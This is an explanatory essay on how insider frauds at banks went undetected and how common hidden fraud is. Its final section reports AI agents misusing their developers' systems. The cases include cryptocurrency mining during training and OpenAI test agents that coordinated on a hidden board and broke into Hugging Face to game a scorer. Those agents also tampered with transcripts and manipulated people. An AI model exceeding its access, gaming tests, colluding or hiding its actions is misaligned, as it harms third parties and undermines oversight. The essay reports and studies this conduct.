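A Paris court convicted Kerviel in 2010 of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data in a computer system. It sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended, barred him for life from working in financial markets, and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion, according to the appeal ruling (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2012). He spent 150 days in prison, Gulf Times reported.

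By the time of the appeal, Kerviel had changed his defence several times, according to the appeal judges' account quoted by France's highest court, the Cour de cassation (2014). He first told investigators that the bank knew nothing, then that it must have known, and then that managers had let him trade because he was making money. But he was losing billions in the first half of 2007, so he argued that his superiors had kept quiet to save their own jobs. In 2012 he claimed for the first time that the bank's entire leadership had been planning since 2006 to blame him for its losses on American subprime mortgages. The judges pointed out that this plan depended on his bets losing money, which nobody could have guaranteed.

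Kerviel also argued, more reasonably, that any manager could have found his trades in the bank's database "in three clicks". The judges accepted that the trades were there. But he had made about 100,000 futures transactions in 2007, and a manager from the IT department testified that only someone who knew what to look for could have found the suspicious ones. His superiors worked from summaries, which the false trades had already altered. Éric Cordelle, his direct manager from April 2007, had received two hours' training on the database and admitted that he did not know how to use it.

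The best evidence against Kerviel is what he said before he settled on this defence. He told the investigating judge that if he had not hidden his positions, the bank would probably have made him cut them. When a friend suggested a holiday in December 2007, while he was dealing with questions from Eurex, he replied that he would be taking it in jail. Both remarks suggest he did not think his bosses approved. The judges also thought that managers who knew about his hidden profit of €1.4 billion, about as much as the whole division earned, would hardly have offered him half the bonus he asked for.

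### What his managers did tolerate

Kerviel's managers let him break one rule. His job excluded bets on the direction of the market, but they tolerated small ones if he closed them the same day. Colleagues saw him bet with 200 or 300 futures at a time, once in front of Cordelle. Kerviel said he had not hidden bets of 400 or 500 contracts, worth roughly €30 million to €50 million. He had told nobody about some 20 larger ones, which reached 6,000 or 7,000 contracts, worth at least €600 million.

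Société Générale's inspectors found e-mails about these same-day bets from as early as November 2004, before Kerviel had formally become a trader. They thought that tolerating the bets had helped him to operate more freely. In October 2007 the desk went €10 million over its limit because he had held shares in three companies overnight without offsetting them. The risk department e-mailed the desk about it, copying his manager and the manager above, and Kerviel confirmed the breach. His manager did not investigate the cause, at a time when Kerviel was secretly taking the same kind of risk with tens of billions.

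The managers were also slow to question his profits. He declared trading profits of €43 million for 2007, 59 per cent of what his desk earned from trading that year. Martial Rouyère, who ran the wider desk, asked Cordelle to analyse the €25 million from trading on the bank's own account because he thought it was high, but Cordelle raised no concerns. Cordelle later explained that turbos pay well in volatile markets and that one person often makes half of a team's profit.

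In January 2008 Cordelle noticed the cash surplus of €1.4 billion in Kerviel's trading book and asked him to lend the money out, but did not ask where it had come from. Kerviel said he took this as a sign that Cordelle knew about the profit. The appeal judges concluded that Cordelle did not know, because two people who shared such a secret would have had no reason to avoid mentioning it to each other. The judges' reading is more plausible, but the exchange also shows that Cordelle had little curiosity about a very large sum.

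### From €4.9 billion to €1 million

Christine Lagarde, then France's finance minister, sent the prime minister a report on the Société Générale scandal on 4 February 2008, less than two weeks after it became public. She found that some of the bank's internal controls had not worked, and that the bank had not always made changes when other controls revealed a problem.

The courts that convicted Kerviel accepted that the bank had supervised him badly, but French case law did not allow a victim's carelessness to reduce the damages for an intentional crime against property. In March 2014 the Cour de cassation abandoned that rule. It upheld the conviction but sent the question of damages to the appeal court in Versailles, which had to decide how far the bank's faults had contributed to the loss.

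In September 2016, the Versailles judges rejected the idea that the bank had been behind Kerviel's trades. They said he could not explain why it would have taken such insane risks, why it would have chosen him, or why he had gone to such lengths to hide what he was doing (Dufour, 2016, *Affaire Kerviel*).

They also strongly criticised Société Générale. In passages that Kerviel's lawyers later quoted to the Cour de cassation (2021), they described its failings as "managerial choices" that favoured risk-taking for profit, not as occasional negligence. According to Business Recorder's *French 'rogue trader' Kerviel must pay 1.0 million euros to bank* (2016), they held that so large a loss could not have happened without "woefully inadequate" checks, however cunning Kerviel was. Their evidence included the bank's own inspection report, according to La Semaine Juridique's *Faute contre fraude*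 (2016).

The judges set Kerviel's damages at €1 million, about 0.02% of the loss, but this is not a precise measure of how they divided the blame. Éric Dezeuze, a lawyer writing in La Semaine Juridique, called the sum almost symbolic next to the bank's loss but crushing for an ordinary person. The state's lawyer had recommended no damages. The French news site Mediapart suggested that the judges thought awarding nothing was too risky because it might undermine the criminal conviction. According to a statement in Société Générale's *Kerviel case*, the state's lawyer also rejected the claim that the bank had known about the trades.

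An employment tribunal in Paris had gone further in June 2016, ruling that the bank had known for a long time that Kerviel was exceeding his limits and had "tolerated" it. It awarded him €455,500, as Bloomberg reported. French employers must start disciplinary proceedings within two months of learning about misconduct, so if the bank had long known about his, it had dismissed him too late.

The Cour d'appel de Paris overturned this decision in its *Arrêt du 19 Décembre 2018* (2018). It held that the criminal conviction had already settled the question, because breach of trust requires that the victim does not know about the abuse. The court classed his misconduct as grave, one step below the most serious category, because it found no proof that he had meant to harm the bank. He still lost the award. The Cour de cassation upheld the ruling in March 2021. In 2018 it had refused to reopen the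 criminal case because he had no new facts to offer, according to *Top French court throws out latest appeal by SocGen rogue trader* (Jarry and Landauro, 2018).

Société Générale's *Les 10 points clés pour comprendre l'affaire Jérôme Kerviel* (2016) presents the judgments as unanimous. But the later employment rulings add little evidence about what managers knew, because the judges had to accept the criminal courts' finding that managers did not know about the fraud. That finding relies partly on testimony from managers who had strong reasons to deny knowing. It is still convincing, mainly because Kerviel's early statements and messages support it.

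### The tax refund

Société Générale also had a financial reason to stress how clever the fraud was. According to Orange, in *Questions grow over SocGen's 2.2 billion euro tax rebate in Kerviel affair*, the bank could deduct the loss from its taxable profits only if its own control failures had not caused the loss. The state refunded almost €1.7 billion in March 2008, the month after Lagarde's criticism, and another €500 million in 2009. Government inspectors had cleared the bank of blame in a report that Lagarde requested.

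Orange's article is about a May 2008 note in which Cédric Bourgeois, an accountant assisting the prosecutors, warned that the bank had an interest in presenting the fraud as complex. He also found it "barely plausible" that Cordelle did not know what Kerviel was doing, given the number of alerts in 2007. Prosecutors did not follow up the note, and someone later shredded it. The bank called it a "supposed document" that had mysteriously appeared after eight years. Nathalie Le Roy, who led the original police investigation, later said that Société Générale had "used" her.

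All of this is a good reason to distrust the bank's account of its own controls. It is weaker evidence that managers knew about the trades, since a refund in 2008 gave nobody a motive to permit them in 2007. Bourgeois inferred from the number of alerts that Cordelle knew, but control staff in several departments had dealt with most of them and seldom told managers. Michael Zollweg, who ran market surveillance at Eurex, told investigators that the bank must have known about the positions because it paid the margin calls. But a bank looks like a single customer to an exchange, and the people at Société Générale who paid the calls did not know whose trades they were paying for.

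### Kweku Adoboli at UBS

In September 2011, less than four years after Kerviel's arrest, the Swiss bank UBS lost about $2.3 billion on trades made by Kweku Adoboli in London. He worked on a desk that dealt in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Like Kerviel, he had started in a support job, was supposed to make trades that offset each other, and hid his bets with fictitious trades that would not settle for some time.

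Adoboli told the jury at his 2012 trial that managers had pushed him to take risks and that colleagues knew he kept a hidden reserve of profits. The jury convicted him of two counts of fraud but cleared him of four counts of false accounting, and the judge sentenced him to seven years.

Days later, the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, fined UBS £29.7 million. Its findings support part of Adoboli's complaint. Nobody had been disciplined when the desk broke its risk limits, so supervisors had not actively discouraged risk-taking. The desk's profits had risen sharply, by more than its end-of-day positions could explain, but nobody investigated why. When the desk asked support staff to suspend $1.6 billion of entries in its profit and loss figures, they agreed without challenging the request. They saw their main job as helping the traders work efficiently. However,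 the regulator did not find that senior managers knew about the fictitious trades.

### The Macquarie trader

Travis Klein, a fairly junior metals trader at the London branch of the Australian bank Macquarie, entered 426 fictitious trades between June 2020 and February 2022 to hide his losses. Closing his positions cost the bank about $57.8 million. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Macquarie £13 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains how he got past each check.

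One team compared Klein's estimate of his daily profit or loss with the bank's figure. It asked for explanations of backdated trades only if their combined effect exceeded $50,000. The team told Klein the threshold, so he entered fictitious trades that offset one another and kept the total below it. He also told the team about backdated trades before anyone asked, and it usually accepted his short or untrue explanations.

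Another team reconciled the bank's records of futures trades with data from the exchanges. But the comparison left out trades with a future clearing date, so Klein kept moving the date forward. In July 2020, the month after he started, staff noticed that some of his trades had sat for days without a match at the exchange. They discussed it with a supervisor but did not resolve it. In November 2021 at least one employee knew that Klein was entering future dates, but Klein continued for another three months.

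Macquarie also monitored cancelled, amended and backdated trades, a check that might have caught Kerviel. Supervisors received a weekly e-mail with thousands of lines of data and a short summary at the top. The summary never flagged exchange-traded futures, because the bank assumed that any problem with them would be caught by the comparison with exchange data, which Klein was already evading.

The bank had known about flaws in the comparison before Klein started, and in 2020 it set up a project to improve its trading controls. The FCA thought he would probably have been caught earlier if the project had worked. In the end, a routine risk report showed a breach of a limit after he closed a trade and reopened it on the same day. He confessed the next day and resigned. The FCA banned him from the industry and would have fined him £72,000 if he had been able to pay, according to CMS's *FCA*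 (2024).

### What had changed since Barings

Leeson ran his own back office, whereas Kerviel, Adoboli and Klein had to deceive other people. Banks also added checks after each scandal. Société Générale began to monitor the full size of positions, cancelled trades and traders' holidays. By 2016 it had spent more than €200 million on making its market activities safer, about 4 per cent of what it lost through Kerviel. Macquarie's loss was too small to endanger the bank, although luck and the size of Klein's bets may explain this as well as better controls do.

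The way staff reacted to a discrepancy had changed much less. France's Banking Commission noted that control staff at Société Générale always looked for an error before they looked for wrongdoing. Kerviel was the person best placed to explain the anomalies he had caused. He was unusually patient with the control staff's questions, and once promised one of them champagne if she could help him resolve a discrepancy. Klein was also best placed to explain the anomalies he had caused. He had a similar relationship with the team that checked his profits, and sometimes agreed a figure with them before they sent it to a wider group.

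### Why a firm might tolerate risk-takers

The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argues in *Accounting for Greed* that rogue trading persists because preventing it conflicts with firms' other goals. Firms profit from competitive traders who like risk and independence, and strict controls cost money and may drive them away. On this view, an occasional disaster is partly a cost of doing business.

Looser controls could appeal to managers even when they are bad for the bank. Suppose they add €40 million a year to profits but lead to a €1 billion fraud once every 20 years on average. The fraud costs the equivalent of €50 million a year, so the bank would do better with strict controls. But a manager who stays for five years has a 77 per cent chance of leaving before any fraud happens, and collects larger bonuses in the meantime.

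Krawiec's argument fits the broken limits at UBS and the "managerial choices" that the Versailles judges condemned. It relies on known scandals and on research in economics, psychology and sociology rather than on records of managers weighing profit against control. Without such records, it is hard to tell a firm that accepted the risk from one that never thought about it. Macquarie fits the argument less well, because its managers had recognised the weakness and started a project to fix it.

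Ian Greener's article *Nick Leeson and the Collapse of Barings Bank* (2006) puts less weight on motives. It treats Leeson as part of a network of people, accounts and technology, and examines how that network held together. This helps explain why his managers in London could feel well informed even though he had shaped most of what they saw. But the article reinterprets a case that official inquiries had already described, and one case cannot show how common such networks are in banks that never collapse.

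Comparative studies have a related weakness. *Behavioural patterns in rogue trading* compares Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli, who had real similarities. All three had worked in support jobs and traded in businesses where large positions were supposed to cancel out. But many honest traders have the same background, and we can learn little about traders whose managers stopped them early from three men who lost enormous sums.

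### What the managers probably knew

The evidence suggests that managers did not know about the schemes but were reluctant to question the profits. The French courts found that Société Générale did not know about Kerviel's hidden positions, and the British regulators did not accuse managers at UBS or Macquarie of knowing about the false trades. The Singapore inspectors, who had doubts about what Barings' managers knew of account 88888, came closest to finding that managers knew. Knowingly tolerating Kerviel's positions would also have made no sense, because at €49 billion they were about one and a half times the bank's capital, and no bonus would have been worth that risk.

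Managers at Barings, Société Générale and UBS saw profits that the authorised business could not easily explain. They might have lost a star trader and part of their own bonuses if they had questioned the profits, and accepting them did the managers no harm until the losses came out. Société Générale later dismissed some of Kerviel's superiors, saying it did so because they had not pursued the checks that would have exposed him sooner, not because they knew what he was doing. It also paid his direct manager a settlement to avoid an employment case that it thought it might lose.

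## What exposes insiders, and how many are never exposed?

Managers rarely ended these schemes by questioning a suspicious profit. Nick Leeson's scheme collapsed because of an outside shock, the fall in share prices after the Kobe earthquake. The year-end capital calculation, a check run for another purpose, began to expose Jérôme Kerviel's fraud, and a question to Deutsche Bank, a counterparty, then confirmed it.

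Rita Crundwell's thefts came to light through both an absence and a tip, when the colleague filling in for her told the mayor. Toshihide Iguchi ended his own scheme by confessing.

Kerviel and Crundwell were both exposed by records they did not control. Outside questions were much less effective when the host institution let the insider draft the answer, as Barings and Société Générale both did when an exchange wrote to them.

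### What fraud examiners find

A few famous cases cannot show which of these endings is most common. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has collected cases from its members since the 1990s. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection and cost $104,000. A few very large frauds raised the average loss to about $1.5 million.

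The ACFE defines occupational fraud as using one's job for personal enrichment by deliberately misusing the employer's resources. A rogue trader whose only gain is a bonus barely fits this definition, so the figures describe embezzlers better than rogue traders.

Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audit found 15 per cent and reviews by managers 13 per cent. External auditors found only 2 per cent, although 83 per cent of the victim organisations had their accounts externally audited. Confessions exposed 1 per cent, so Iguchi's letter was unusual.

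Tips were common but not especially fast:

| How the fraud came to light | Median duration (months) |
|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring | 6 |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 7 |
| Account reconciliation | 8 |
| Tip, internal audit, management review, document examination or accident | 12 |
| Confession | 14 |
| External audit | 18 |
| Notification by police | 24 |

These figures do not prove that monitoring would have caught the longer frauds sooner. Automated checks may mostly catch crude thefts, while the police hear about the frauds that got past every internal check.

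Longer frauds cost more. A third of the cases were detected within six months and had a median loss of $40,000, while the 5 per cent that lasted more than five years had a median loss of $1,115,000. Only 22 per cent lasted more than two years, as Leeson's and Kerviel's schemes did. In banking and financial services, the median duration was eight months.

The perpetrator's rank made a large difference:

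| Perpetrator | Share of cases (%) | Median duration (months) | Median loss ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41 | 8 | 50,000 |
| Manager | 41 | 14 | 125,000 |
| Owner or executive | 16 | 23 | 475,000 |

Owners and executives kept their frauds going almost three times as long as ordinary employees did, and took more than three times as much per month. A senior person can overrule a check, and staff may be afraid to report the boss. Truong My Lan, who had her own people in charge of the bank, is an extreme example. Organisations also left 12 per cent of owners and executives unpunished, compared with 2 per cent of employees.

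Frauds were shorter at organisations with stronger controls. The median fraud lasted 8 months at organisations that carried out surprise audits and 16 months at those that did not. Where staff had to rotate jobs or take holidays, the median was 8 months, compared with 12 elsewhere, but only 27 per cent of the victims had such a rule.

### The limits of these figures

The ACFE's cases are not a random sample, even of the frauds that investigators find. In a 2025 online survey, the ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest fraud they had investigated since January 2024. About 29 per cent had investigated more than 20 cases in two years, so their largest was probably far from typical. The investigation also had to be finished, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who the culprit was. The ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use fewer than a quarter of them.

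The data leave out undiscovered frauds, such as that of a bookkeeper who has been stealing for 15 years and has not been caught. The 12-month median therefore describes only how long detected frauds last. The ACFE reports that organisations lose 5 per cent of their revenue to fraud each year, but that figure is the examiners' opinion, not a measurement.

The data on controls show only a correlation. Organisation size may explain some of it, since 85 per cent of organisations with at least 100 employees had a hotline for reporting fraud, compared with 24 per cent of smaller ones. Employee support programmes were associated with a 36 per cent lower median loss, but the median fraud lasted 12 months with or without them. These programmes might reduce theft by easing the secret money troubles that Donald Cressey described, but well-run organisations may also be more likely to offer them.

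Better detection can make losses look smaller without preventing any. Suppose two companies each suffer ten frauds, nine of $10,000 and one of $1 million. The company with good controls finds all ten, so its median known loss is $10,000. The other finds only the largest, so its median known loss is $1 million. Someone comparing only the known cases could conclude that good controls cut the median loss by 99 per cent, even though both companies lost the same amount.

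### Frauds that employers keep quiet

An employer may discover a fraud without the public hearing of it. In the ACFE's survey, victims reported 54 per cent of cases to law enforcement, down from 69 per cent in the 2008 edition. Among those that did not report, 51 per cent considered internal discipline sufficient and 35 per cent feared bad publicity.

Company records also show far more misconduct than court records do. *The frequency of corporate misconduct* (Soltes, 2019) reports an average of more than two confirmed instances per firm per week in the confidential files of several large multinationals. These included misconduct other than fraud, and a few large firms may not be typical.

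When employers keep fraud quiet, it is also hard to tell who has committed it before. The ACFE found that 85 per cent of perpetrators had no known history of being disciplined for fraud. Some were probably first offenders, but others may have left an earlier employer that never found out or never told anyone. Mason Wilder, the ACFE's research director, warns in Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening as Fraud Prevention* (2026) that fraudsters whom employers dismiss without reporting can commit the same fraud elsewhere, with nothing for a background check to find.

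### The Arthur Andersen experiment

The amount of undiscovered fraud is harder to estimate. The law article *Corporate Crime and Punishment* points out that the US government measures the rates of most other crimes but not of corporate crime. The economist Luigi Zingales told Fortune in 2023 that "the only thing you observe is the crimes that are caught".

Zingales and two colleagues got around this problem by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest American accounting firms. Andersen had audited the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists were also looking for another scandal like Enron's, as were short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

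Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all large and listed in the US. They counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients could not have deterred these frauds, because they had already begun.

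The method needs two assumptions. One is that the same share of companies, F, was committing fraud in both groups. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients. If d is the normal chance of detection, then:

- share caught among other companies = F × d
- share caught among former Andersen clients = F × 1
- d = share caught among other companies ÷ share caught among former Andersen clients

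F cancels out, so the researchers can estimate d without knowing how common fraud is. For example, the study's totals imply that 117 of the 2,404 other companies (4.9 per cent) had a restatement, a correction to accounts already published, compared with 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4 per cent). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a detection rate of 34 per cent.

Dyck and colleagues did this for four measures of misconduct:

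| Measure | Cases in both groups | Estimated share detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 29 |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34 |
| Securities-fraud lawsuits | 63 | 47 |
| Enforcement releases by the US markets regulator | 59 | 52 |

Their best estimate, which combines the first two rows, is that about one third of corporate fraud is detected (95 per cent confidence interval 24 to 45 per cent). They preferred these measures because new auditors were well placed to find false accounts but much less likely to discover, say, that a company had failed to tell shareholders about price-fixing.

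In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing this by the detection rate of 0.33 gives an estimate of about 10 per cent for all such fraud, detected or not.

### How far to trust the one-third figure

Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other companies on eight measures for 1998–2000, including statistical scores that predict false accounting, and found no sign that the clients were more dishonest. The two groups also had similar rates of exposed misconduct in 2004–2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded. If Andersen's clients had been more dishonest, more frauds would have surfaced among them even without extra scrutiny, and the study would exaggerate how much fraud stays hidden elsewhere.

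The later comparison is more reassuring about the companies than about Andersen. If Andersen had been unusually lenient, its clients might have behaved worse while it audited them and improved once it was gone. The earlier comparison addresses this possibility better, though it might have missed frauds that Andersen had helped to conceal.

The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud at former Andersen clients is almost certainly false, and if some stayed hidden, the true detection rate is below one third. The rate is also below one third if the Enron scandal made auditors more careful with all their clients. Enforcement releases are an especially incomplete record, since the regulator took no action against the fraudster Bernard Madoff despite six substantive complaints.

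The estimate also rests on small numbers. Auditors exposed 21 frauds, 14 at other companies and only 7 at former Andersen clients. If they had exposed 4 at former Andersen clients instead of 7, the estimated detection rate would have been 51 per cent instead of 29. Restatements provide much firmer numbers, but Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that a restatement is not the same as fraud. A nervous new auditor may also have insisted on corrections that a more relaxed one would have let pass. Even the securities frauds are only alleged, because the companies settled the lawsuits before any court ruled on intent.

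The estimate has also changed. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), an early draft of the same study, put the detection rate at one quarter and the share of large companies committing fraud at one in seven.

Other methods suggest that even less misconduct is detected. *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation* (Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues, 2020) uses past enforcement cases to predict which companies were misrepresenting their finances. It estimates that 22.3 per cent of companies do so in an average year and that regulators eventually punish only 3.5 per cent of those that start. *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?* (Zakolyukina, 2018) models chief executives who can misstate earnings to raise the share price. Dyck and colleagues report that this model implies a detection rate of 6 per cent.

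These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Many companies correct their accounts or settle with shareholders without a regulator punishing them. In each estimate, most misreporting escapes the form of detection measured, but the fraction depends heavily on the definition.

These studies mostly cover companies misleading their investors, often on behalf of executives who have strong reasons to keep the fraud secret. None of them measures employees defrauding their employer, and an employer losing money to a bookkeeper wants to find out. Internal fraud might therefore be discovered more often than one time in three, although many internal thefts are small enough to go unnoticed. The Andersen study shows that a large share of fraud could plausibly stay hidden, but it does not estimate that share for rogue traders or embezzlers.

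### Why "they were all caught" proves little

Leeson, Kerviel, Iguchi and Crundwell are famous because they were caught. A trader who won back a hidden loss and deleted the false entries would not be among the famous cases, so we can learn almost nothing from them about an insider's chance of escaping. In the coin-tossing example, 31 of every 32 traders are never caught.

Famous cases also distort how schemes appear to develop. Suppose there are 100 schemes, of which 20 keep growing and 80 stay small. If 19 of the growing schemes and 16 of the small ones are discovered, more than half of the known schemes are growing ones, although only a fifth of all schemes are. Of the 65 that stay hidden, 64 are small. Someone who studied only the known cases would conclude that hidden schemes usually grow until they collapse.

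The same distortion affects the evidence on how frauds end. Leeson's losses grew until Barings could not pay, so his scheme would have collapsed even if every colleague had kept quiet. A clerk who steals $500 a month does not strain the employer's finances that way. That scheme may come to light only if a colleague speaks up or someone checks the right account. Otherwise, it may continue until the clerk retires.

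However, hidden schemes can also be large. Dyck and colleagues cite the Japanese company Olympus, which concealed a $730 million loss for 20 years, partly through bad acquisitions. Olympus executives hid that loss from investors, but Iguchi also hid a very large loss from his employer for more than a decade.

The famous cases are still good evidence of how checks can fail, since one example is enough to show that a bank can fund bets it does not know about. To learn how often insiders escape, investigators would have to examine people without waiting for signs of trouble, for example by auditing trading desks at random. The Andersen study comes closer to this than any collection of scandals, because hundreds of companies came under scrutiny because of their auditor, not because anyone had caught them.

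## Have AI agents misused the firms that run them?

AI agents have used their developers' computers and network access for unauthorised purposes, mostly to complete tasks they had been given. The most serious known cases happened while AI companies were training or testing models. These were still real incidents, because the agents reached real computer systems and nobody had planned for them to do so. In a staged test, researchers invent a company and observe how an agent responds to a temptation.

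Developers can search for misconduct in a way that banks could not, by reviewing thousands of past runs that nobody found suspicious at the time. They can do this because an agent's run normally leaves a transcript of its actions, often with its reasoning (the text the model writes as it works through a problem).

### Cryptocurrency mining by ROME

ROME is an agent for software work, built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Its developers describe in *Let It Flow* (2025) how they discovered the mining. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the servers where they were training ROME. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing huge numbers of calculations.

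The developers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular times in different training runs, so they compared the times with their records of the agent's activity. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code, and the developers found in the logs that the agent had started these actions itself. It had diverted some of its training processors to mining. In one case it had also opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside the company.

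None of the agent's tasks called for the mining or the connection. The developers attribute both to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. They do not say how much currency ROME mined or who would have received it, and they report no attempt to hide the mining. The firewall's alerts came before any sign of the activity in the training results.

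This is the real incident closest to embezzlement, because the company paid for computing power that did nothing for its project. The evidence for a motive is much weaker, since an agent that tries out many actions during training may start a mining program without any plan for the money.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, which requires an agent to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the full extent of its models' abilities. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from each other, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

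The agents could use OpenAI's computing power and an internal service that supplied software packages. They used this service to post messages to one another and to reach the internet. They had begun posting messages during training. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking whether any other agent had it, and others soon began leaving notes too.

OpenAI invited investigators from METR, which studies the dangers of advanced AI models, and from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, using login credentials they had found exposed on the internet and flaws in the company's systems. According to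 OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to get around this check, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have got full marks at the start, and the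 break-in gained them nothing.

OpenAI (2026) initially reported on 21 July that the models had been after the test answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the scoring program mattered more to the agents. They examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. An AI model sorted the agents' reasoning into these groups, and the investigators did not have time to check its work closely.

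The agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. A few agents refused to join. Within the group, one agent vetoed a proposal to e-mail a dataset's owner because it would have meant manipulating a real person. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

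The agents tried to conceal their cheating, mainly from the scoring program. At least a fifth of the agents studied expressed interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain false entries. Every false entry that Wijk and colleagues found was a small test and easy to spot, and they saw no agent succeed in rewriting earlier entries. The agents rarely tried to deceive people. In one of the clearest attempts, an agent wrote a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

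The investigators could not rule out better-hidden deception, partly because they relied on AI agents to read transcripts that were often millions of words long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models used in the attack. Only about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on Sol, and the rest ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the investigators' report, but they judged that the report mentioned every important redaction.

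### Who noticed the attack

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion, and by 13 July the company had locked the agents out. When it announced the break-in three days later (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026), it knew the attacker was an autonomous AI system but did not know who ran it.

OpenAI had received several earlier warnings about its agents:

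| Date in 2026 | Warning at OpenAI | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders responsible for security incidents were still unaware of the board in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network | Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that it need not stop |
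| 5 July | The package service had failed, and staff found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaw and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents the next day |

The response in June closely resembled that of the control staff at Société Générale, who found an explanation for each of Jérôme Kerviel's anomalies and moved on. It also harmed OpenAI itself, because between 13 and 19 July agents turned back to the company's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI already automatically monitored its models' reasoning in many other settings, but not in these tests. It calculated afterwards that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

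### Other incidents found in 2026

Anthropic found its own cases by searching about 141,000 old transcripts of security tests in which its Claude models might have had internet access. On 30 July it reported three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August it scanned some transcripts that the first search had missed and found a fourth case, which dated from January and had apparently gone unnoticed for about seven months.

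In the first three cases, a mistake in another company's testing environment had left the models connected to the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a further incident on 4 August. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports that agents in that test invented human identities and used them to manipulate people.

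Moody also describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks. From 26 May, some made edits under what looked like the name of a site administrator. Nobody has established why they did this. OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki long before the case became public in September, so companies may know about such incidents well before the public does.

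### METR's catalogue

METR had begun collecting smaller incidents before these break-ins became public. By June 2026, its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intentions. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. It found elements of both in 25 cases. In 5 cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if the companies had applied it.

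METR took 18 of the incidents from its own tests of what models can do, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 successful attempts at cheating. Another 24, most of which probably happened during real use, came from public documents, and companies supplied the other 2 anonymously. METR left out any test designed to provoke misbehaviour.

These choices make the catalogue useful for learning what agents have done but not how often they do it. Anthropic's published reports on its new models supplied 21 of the 44 incidents, which may only mean that Anthropic discloses more than its competitors. Like the fraud examiners' surveys, the catalogue leaves out whatever companies missed or kept to themselves. METR acknowledges that much more severe incidents could exist.

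The false transcript entries at OpenAI came later and make the finding about logs less reassuring, even though they were only tests. METR has not changed its general view of how well agents hide things. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) still judged in October that current models are "relatively bad" at concealing misbehaviour from human reviewers, because the recent incidents had left so much evidence.

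### Small rogue deployments

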